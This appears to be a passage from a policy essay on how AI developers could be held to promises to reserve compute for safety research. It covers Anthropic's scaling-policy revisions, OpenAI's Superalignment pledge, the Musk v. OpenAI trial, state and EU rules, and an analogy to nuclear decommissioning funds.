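An auditable clause would have exposed OpenAI's shortfall within months, but the company's executives could still have accepted the embarrassment. A company that can revise its own promise will usually keep it only while breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. During a takeoff, the promised chips become more valuable every month, so the incentive to break the promise grows.

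### A promise that gets more expensive

Suppose a company promises its safety team 10,000 chips for three years. In the first year, each chip would earn $10,000 more in some other use, and this gain triples every year. Tripling is not an extreme assumption, since Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spent on customers rose about sixfold in a year. Withholding the chips from the team for a year would cost the company $250 million: $150 million to replace researchers who left in protest and $100 million in lost trust among customers and recruits.

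| Year | What the chips would earn elsewhere | Cost of withholding them | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $250 million | Keep the promise |
| 2 | $300 million | $250 million | Break it |
| 3 | $900 million | $250 million | Break it |

A company may sincerely promise to reserve a share of its compute and AI labour for safety research, then find that keeping the promise is no longer its best plan when the time comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Researchers who foresee it will discount the promise from the start, so a company that wants to use the promise to recruit them has a reason to make it binding.

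The company could agree to pay a penalty. If each year of withholding the chips cost it another $750 million, the total would be $1 billion a year, and it would keep its promise in all three years. But in a fourth year the chips would earn $2.7 billion elsewhere, and the penalty would be too small. A penalty fixed in dollars weakens as chips become more valuable, so the company would have to set the penalty as a multiple of what the chips are worth at the time.

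Most companies face no such penalty, so their promises depend on other deterrents, such as the threat of losing staff. That threat has worked at OpenAI at least once. According to New Yorker reporting quoted by thezvi, executives in the company's early years discussed getting world powers to compete to fund it, but dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley, one of the plan's critics, thought Altman always cared more about losing staff than about the plan's dangers, though Brockman says he was never serious about the plan. But the resignations of 2024 did not get the Superalignment team the chips it had been promised. As AI systems do more of the research, a company loses less when its researchers leave, so the threat would weaken while the chips became more valuable.

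Investors could push for or against a safety share. Heath thought the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had taken on its monitoring costs as a listed company. But when Anthropic, newly listed, announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next model, its shares rose 8 percent, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. One day's share price is weak evidence, and a short delay costs much less than permanently reserving some of a company's chips. Courts could also impose costs, but only if someone has the right to sue.

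### Policies and board votes

Publishing a policy is the weakest way for a company to bind itself, because its managers can rewrite the policy. A board resolution is a little stronger because the chief executive can't reverse it alone, but a majority of the directors can at any meeting. No frontier developer is known to have passed a board resolution that reserves compute for safety.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, falls somewhere between the two. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the policy for the eighth time in under three years. The policy concerns safeguards rather than compute, but it is the best-documented test of whether a promise of this kind lasts.

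The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, made conditional promises. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place for it, or pause if it could not. For a while the promise worked. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, and it says the policy prompted it to build them.

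### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. Anthropic now keeps two lists of safety measures. One contains measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

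Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can already make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen.

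Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. By the time a long laboratory trial had finished, stronger models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company would be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable states.

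These reasons rested on the argument that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

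Anthropic's case is much like the worked example. Anthropic kept its promise while, by its own account, the burden of the safeguards was reasonable. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been far more burdensome.

The timing is also awkward. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company judged on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The timing does not prove a motive, and Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so it did not simply avoid the work.

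thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also pointed out that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic had let people believe that the promise was binding, and some of them felt misled.

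Even so, Williams and Freund came to accept the change. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also saw that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Many conditional promises of compute would have the same problem.

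Their most useful suggestion is that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, which would come close to a safety share. At present the Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the company decides how much is sufficient.

In November 2026 Anthropic showed more restraint than its critics might have expected, putting off its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports more specifically that Anthropic moved pre-training, the first stage of building a model, from November to January, and HuffPost Greece reports the same. Mathur adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety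 and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The delay shows that a company can hold back while its rivals press ahead. But Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, and it could move the staff back in the spring.

### Charters and public purposes

A company can write its promise into its charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and its owners' rights. Changing the charter usually takes a vote of shareholders as well as directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. But such purposes are so broad that a board could plausibly claim to serve the public whether it gave safety 2 percent of the company's compute or 20 percent. To bind the company, the charter would have to state the share itself. No frontier developer is known to have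 put one in its charter.

OpenAI's Charter is a different kind of document, a statement of principles published in 2018. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any other safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. Staff called this the merge-and-assist clause. It went much further than any promise of compute, because OpenAI was promising to give up the race.

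According to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made preserving the clause his top safety demand while OpenAI negotiated an investment from Microsoft in 2019. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". By Amodei's account, Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it, but Altman does not remember this.

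Amodei now runs a rival company, so his account needs some caution. The clause has also never really been tested, since OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to deserve its help. But if the provision was as he described it, Microsoft could have used its contract to stop OpenAI from merging, while nobody outside the company could have made it merge, because the people the Charter was meant to protect had no contract.

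OpenAI has revised more formal arrangements as well. Altman told early recruits that it would remain a pure non-profit, and some accepted large pay cuts to join. It later added a company that capped investors' profits, and in October 2025 it removed the cap. The OpenAI Foundation now owns 26 percent of the company.

### A trust with power over the board

Outsiders can also hold some power over the directors. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

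The trust has gained some influence over safety decisions. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous, the trust and the board must both approve the report. But the board only has to consult the trust on changes to the scaling policy. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the trustees may well have agreed with the decision.

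To protect a safety share, a trust would need a veto over any reduction in it and a way to find out how much compute the safety team received. Its members would also have to be willing to use the veto against the people who run the company. OpenAI's non-profit board had formal power over the company in 2023, but it could not make its dismissal of Altman last. All but one of the OpenAI Foundation's directors now also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

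### Giving someone else the chips

Microsoft's veto suggests a better design, in which the developer makes its promise to somebody who can enforce it and wants to. A developer could sign a contract with a cloud provider and an independent safety institute, agreeing to pay for the institute to use 10,000 chips for four years. The institute would hold the account and decide which jobs to run. The developer could take the chips back only with the institute's consent, or by breaking the contract and facing a claim for damages.

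No frontier developer is known to have reserved compute for safety through a contract with an outside institute. Such a contract would also have to cover access to the developer's unreleased models. An institute that hoped for a second contract might be slow to enforce the first.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei counts Anthropic's recent contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund among the company's costly choices. Unlike a cash grant, stock rises in value with the company, so a safety fund that held some could buy more compute as the developer grew, though it would still have to find someone to sell it that compute.

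Paying in advance strengthens a supply contract, because a developer that has already paid for four years of capacity can't cut off the institute's compute by delaying a quarterly payment. Prepayment achieves little, however, if the developer keeps the chips in its own data centre, where a manager can still assign them to another team. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how independent the party controlling access is from the developer.

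Separating the hardware is evidently practical. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It did this to stop theft, but the same kind of separation could also protect safety researchers' compute.

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build stronger ones is a brief ring-fence for AI labour. The rule does not apply to safety research, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, a report on a Russian technology site. Safety researchers could therefore use the best model for two weeks while capability researchers used an older one. This is the reverse of withholding the newest model from safety work out of caution. However, the rule does not assign any agents to safety, and Anthropic can end the experiment when it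 likes.

The strongest device is a penalty paid to a third party. In the worked example, the company could deposit $750 million with a bank at the start of each year. If an auditor confirmed that the safety team had received its chips, the bank would return the money with interest. Otherwise, the bank would pay it to a charity that funds alignment research. The company could not cancel the payment alone, and nobody would have to sue to collect it. The charity should not depend on the company for models or money, or the company might persuade it to return the payment.

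A company that keeps its promise gets its deposit back, so making one costs little unless the company expects to break the promise. Refusing to make a deposit would therefore be some evidence of the company's intentions, though a company might also refuse because it distrusted the auditor. No AI developer is known to have agreed to forfeit a deposit for breaking a promise about compute.

### How often do companies keep voluntary promises?

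In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

A company that did the work without publishing anything would also have scored zero, so these figures partly measure openness. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, even though it failed to deliver the compute it had promised in the same month that it made its White House commitments. A good score on testing and disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a company will set aside chips for safety research.

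Anthropic's own records show something similar. In 2024 it admitted several small breaches of its scaling policy, including finishing a set of tests three days late. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of its goals, building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic graded this itself, but it had published the goal and the deadline in advance. It abandoned the promise that could have stopped it from training or releasing a model.

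### The case against binding

If a safety share is hard to change, a company may have to waste compute on a safety team that is short of ideas or reviewers. Anthropic came to consider detailed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid", and a percentage chosen years in advance could have the same problem. A sensible contract could let the company lower the share with a year's notice and the trustees' consent, so that it could adjust as it learned more but could not suddenly take compute away from safety research.

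A binding share might also keep compute from work that would make AI safer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined" with general progress. For example, researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only because capability research had produced models that reason in writing. A rule that counted only pure safety research might have discouraged that capability research. But a company can use this argument to describe almost any capability project as useful for safety, and counting mixed work toward the share at half its value would meet much of the objection.

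The most serious objection is that binding promises put careful companies at a disadvantage, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. That objection is much weaker against a moderate safety share than against a pause. In Gan's model, moving ten percentage points of a developer's compute from capability research to safety lengthens an 18-month takeoff by about 1.3 months, or between five and six weeks. Anthropic voluntarily gave up at least that much time in November. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies, so the delay does matter. But a company that can accept such a delay by choice can probably commit to one in advance. The objection is stronger against a share of 30 or 40 points, and a developer might reasonably make that conditional on its rivals doing the same, provided that someone other than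 the developer judged whether they had.

### Is one company's restraint enough?

In his September 2026 essay, written after the break-in at Hugging Face, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he believed that "broader interventions are required". He thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards. He thought companies' own frameworks, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, should then become "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

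Others in the industry had reached a similar view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. A joint statement reproduced by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark says every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

These people would have to keep the promises, so their doubts deserve weight. They also have an interest in the conclusion, because a company waiting for a rule that binds everyone has a reason not to bind itself in the meantime. Pachocki does not use the argument that way, since he promises restraint whatever others do. But OpenAI would decide when restraint was needed and for how long. Outsiders could not enforce a pause that lasts until the company judges it safe to resume, whereas a contract could at least specify a safety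 share as a number.

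## Could law or regulators enforce a safety share?

A developer's public announcements may create legal duties even if it has signed no contract with an outsider. Nobody is known to have sued OpenAI over its 2023 compute pledge, but the possible claims show how far a public promise can be enforced in court.

### Could anyone have sued over the 2023 pledge?

A contract needs definite terms and something given in exchange. OpenAI made its compute pledge in a blog post to the public, which gave nothing in return, and courts rarely treat such an announcement as an offer that a reader can accept. The Superalignment researchers had employment contracts, but they could have sued for breach only if those contracts mentioned the compute, and none is known to. Even then, a researcher would have struggled to show how much compute OpenAI owed and when. A court would probably have awarded money rather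 than ordered OpenAI to provide the compute.

Under promissory estoppel, courts can sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out. This doctrine suits the researchers better, since some of them may have turned down other jobs because of the pledge. But California courts require a clear and unambiguous promise, and in interviews in the summer of 2023 Leike left open who would get the compute and how much.

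A researcher could also have claimed that OpenAI lied to recruit staff. Under California's labour code, an employer that uses knowingly false statements about a job to get someone to move for it owes double damages. In 1996 the state's supreme court let Andrew Lazar, who had moved from New York to Los Angeles for a job, sue his employer over promises it allegedly never meant to keep. To prove fraud, the researcher would have to show that OpenAI did not intend to deliver the compute when it made the announcement, not just that it broke its promise. Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic would help. But Leike wrote the announcement with Sutskever and then spent months trying to get the chips, which suggests that they meant it.

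Consumer law covers misleading statements even where there is no contract. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company's claims about its own conduct can qualify. In 2002 California's supreme court let the activist Marc Kasky sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. OpenAI said it was "dedicating" a fifth of its compute, which sounds more like a statement of fact than a prediction. But private plaintiffs under California's main statute must have lost money or property because of the statement, and probably few people subscribed to ChatGPT because of the Superalignment team. The state's attorney general does not need to show such a loss, so would have had a stronger case.

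Securities law protects investors who lose money because a company misled them. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in 2023, so only people who bought its shares privately could have sued under it. They would have had to show that the missing compute made their shares worth less, which would have been hard because most investors would probably have expected the chips to earn more in products than in safety research. A listed developer that published a false figure for its safety share would be more exposed, because it is liable for material errors in its prospectus, but its shareholders would still have to show a loss.

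### Musk v. OpenAI

Charity law came closest to a real test. OpenAI's parent is a charity and must use its assets for its stated purposes. State attorneys general can enforce that duty, and in some cases so can donors who attached conditions to their gifts. Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. The suit did not concern the compute pledge, but it raised the question of whether outsiders can hold OpenAI to its founding promises.

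In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the charity claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she found that Musk could try to enforce his conditions even though he had donated through an intermediary. But she had already ruled that Musk and a former director, Shivon Zilis, could not sue over alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors because neither was still involved with the organisation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Former Superalignment researchers might well meet the same obstacle.

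Musk also lacked a written contract. The judge called his donations "a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025). In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said no evidence showed any restriction on the gifts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The Superalignment researchers, by contrast, could point to a written public promise with a number in it, but they had given OpenAI no money on condition that it kept the promise.

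Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial, leaving two of his original 26 claims, according to Fortune (2026). These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly profited from his gifts.

Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI largely out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to the Associated Press. She let Musk's expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describe various harms but ruled that the word "extinction" would be prejudicial, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. The size of the risks had little bearing on the jury's question, which was whether OpenAI had broken conditions attached to Musk's gifts.

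Witnesses still talked about OpenAI's safety teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified that the company became more focused on products and that its mission would be hard to achieve without the work of the teams it closed. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. That answer would be awkward for anyone arguing that the mission obliges OpenAI to reserve compute for safety research.

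Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director who works on AI security, told the jury that about 200 people worked on safety and that he had not seen the company put profit first. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the 200 included teams working on guardrails and investigations. Because the count includes staff working on product safeguards, it is a poor measure of how much compute goes to alignment research. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired, said safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission and that a non-profit board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review. He was assuming Musk's lawyers could prove this had happened.

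On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. A claimant has three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The jurors found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust failed as a result. The verdict form, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing.

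The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. His lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so they could appeal without waiting for the rest of the case, which mostly concerns competition law. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account that follows the case into August, the judge had not granted this and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Schrager reported in the Daily Journal that she had twice left the question of timing to the jury as a dispute of fact. Appeal courts usually defer to findings of fact.

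The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or whether a public promise can bind a company. The January ruling is more useful for planning a safety share because it suggests that a donor who gave a developer's charity money for alignment compute, on written conditions, could sue if the charity used it for something else. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

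The time limits would also make the compute pledge harder to enforce if a court treated it as a charitable duty. Until July 2027, OpenAI could say that its four years had not ended. After that, it could say that everyone had known about the shortage since May 2024, so the three years for suing had run out in May 2027, two months before the compute was due. A court might reject one of these arguments, but a claimant would have to defeat both.

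### Rules that could turn a published share into a duty

Since 2025, lawmakers and regulators have given some safety promises legal force. None of the rules in this table sets a percentage.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach the division of compute? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Only if the developer puts a share in its framework |
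| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Nearly the same | Only if the developer puts a share in its framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual outside audits from 2028 | It sets no share, though an auditor might check one the developer had adopted |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must give the people responsible for severe risks enough resources, including compute | Yes, but only for managing risk, and without a number |
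| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to the Delaware and California attorneys general | On safety and security, directors must consider only the company's mission | Arguably |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Monitoring, internal controls, auditors and a board committee | No, and it is voluntary |

#### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. None of the topics is compute or budgets, and the closest is a requirement to describe "internal governance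 practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest of the framework.

Nothing in the list stops a developer from adding a safety share. If OpenAI had written its 20 percent pledge into a framework under this law, it would have had to deliver the compute, and California's attorney general could have sued if it did not. The law would also have barred OpenAI from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting the shortfall to the attorney general.

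However, a company can amend its framework. If the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI could have cut the share from 20 percent to 2 and explained that its research priorities had changed. A framework that promised no share would also have been legal, so the law gives companies a reason not to volunteer one.

The penalty is small too. It depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Lawmakers had reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Anthropic spent about $2 million an hour on compute in the first half of 2026, so the maximum would have covered about half an hour of that spending. The total penalty would depend heavily on whether a court treated a year's shortfall as one violation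 or hundreds.

The law's ban on false statements may be more useful. It applies to any materially false or misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even one outside the framework. A blog post that said "our safety team receives 20 percent of our compute", when the team received 2 percent, could break the law. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt, which would protect most sincere promises about the future. So the ban works best against a company that claims to be keeping its pledge when it isn't.

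New York's law has the same duty to follow a published framework and the same good-faith exception, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue over false statements and failures to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It might be able to use that power to require developers to report how they divide their compute, but a minimum share would probably need new legislation.

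Under both laws, an attorney general has to learn of a shortfall before suing over it. Illinois's annual audits would help, because an auditor could ask for the scheduler's logs if the company had committed to a safety share in the audited documents.

#### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm from loss of control. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

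One measure in that chapter requires signatories to define who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risks. Their management bodies must then make sure these people have resources appropriate to the risks, and the code lists staff, money, access to information and computational resources. Of the six rules in the table, only this one names compute as something a safety function must have.

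If the measure had applied to OpenAI in 2023, its managers would have had to explain why a team responsible for a severe risk was repeatedly refused the chips it requested. They might have had a good answer, because the code covers risks from the company's own models and the Superalignment team was studying systems that did not exist yet. A developer could give very little compute to long-term alignment research and still reasonably say that its monitoring and testing teams had all they needed. "Appropriate" is also a flexible word, and regulators have no established share to measure it against.

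From August 2026 the European Commission can impose much larger fines than California can, up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Anthropic's accounts imply revenue of about $16 billion from customers in the first half of 2026, so a full year at that rate would put its maximum fine at about $1 billion. Because the fine is for breaking the Act itself, a company that ignored the measure on resources could try to show that it had controlled its risks in some other way.

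#### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed consent from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. The agreement left the non-profit's board in charge of the business while making it easier for investors to profit, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. OpenAI also accepted conditions on safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release, and the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

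That last condition might apply to how OpenAI divides its compute. If the amount of compute for alignment research counts as a safety question, the directors cannot refuse it on the grounds that the chips would earn more elsewhere. OpenAI could reply that compute is an ordinary budget matter, or that its mission also requires capability research, since it aims to build AGI. No court has considered the point. The committee's power to halt a release would not by itself give safety researchers any chips, but the committee could make a release conditional on research that needed them.

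At the trial, Eddy told the jury that the foundation operated under the oversight of "not 1 but 2" attorneys general. They have advantages over Musk, since they do not have to prove that they made a donation, and OpenAI has made commitments directly to them. But an attorney general is an elected official with many other duties, and a researcher who thinks OpenAI is breaking a condition can only complain and hope that the attorney general acts. Some of the foundation's promises would be hard for anyone to enforce, such as its $25 billion commitment, which has no time frame.

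### Mandated shares, compute taxes and public compute

A law could require a minimum share, but no legislature is known to have passed such a law. Bengio and colleagues called on companies and public funders to set aside a third of their research budgets for safety, but did not draft a statute. The AI Futures Project's minimums for safety and customer service come closest to a rule that lawmakers could adopt.

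A mandate would remove a careful company's main excuse for not reserving compute, because its American rivals would have to give up compute as well. It would also give every developer a reason to label as much of its work as possible as safety research, and a regulator would have to dispute those labels in court against companies that know far more about the work. A narrower law could require developers to publish their safety share without setting a minimum. California could do this by adding compute to the ten topics in SB 53, and the existing ban on false statements would then apply to the figure.

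A tax on compute would avoid some of the arguments about definitions, because it is much easier to measure a company's total spending on compute than to determine what the compute is for. The government could spend the proceeds on safety research outside the companies. A 4 percent tax on Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $360 million, roughly what the company seems to have spent on compute for safety research.

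The tax would do little to change how a company divides its compute, even if lawmakers exempted safety research. A company would then save, say, ten cents in tax for each dollar of compute it moved to safety research, but Anthropic was earning far more than that on each dollar of compute it spent on paying customers. The exemption would also bring back the argument about what counts as safety research.

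Governments can also build or rent chips for researchers. So far, SB 53 only orders a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute, which would support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". If the state funds the work, a consortium must report to the legislature by January 2027 and will then dissolve. The law does not reserve any of the cluster for safety research, which would have to compete with other uses. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a similar national resource since 2024 and gives computing time to academics in many fields through it.

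A major advantage of public compute over a pledge is that no developer can take it back during a takeoff. A legislature can cut the budget for public compute, but it does so openly and usually more slowly than a manager can reassign chips.

### The example of nuclear decommissioning

The US nuclear industry must already set resources aside for safety. A closed power station earns nothing, but someone still has to dismantle it and deal with the radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires owners to show, while they still have a licence, that the money will be available. For a large pressurised-water reactor, the minimum is $105 million in 1986 dollars, which owners must adjust for the rising cost of labour, energy and waste burial. They can pay in advance, build up a fund over time or provide a guarantee. A fund must be separate from the owner's other assets and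 outside its control, and owners must report on it at least every two years.

A safety share could copy several of these features, all of which OpenAI's pledge lacked: the amount rises with costs, the owner cannot borrow from the fund in a bad year, and the regulator hears about a shortfall long before the plant closes.

The comparison with nuclear decommissioning funds fails in other ways. Engineers have dismantled reactors before, so they can estimate the cost and tell when the work is finished. Nobody knows how much research it takes to align a superintelligent system, or how to confirm that it has succeeded. Decommissioning money can also be invested, and may grow until the plant closes, whereas safety researchers need compute early and chips lose value every year in reserve. A fund could hold money and rent chips later, but during a takeoff developers might already have contracted for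 nearly all of them.

The nuclear regulator also has a licensing power that no American AI regulator has. A company cannot run a reactor without a licence, so the commission can insist on the fund before the plant produces any electricity. Frontier developers need no federal licence to train a model, so a regulator who found the safety share missing would usually be acting after the chips had been used for other work.
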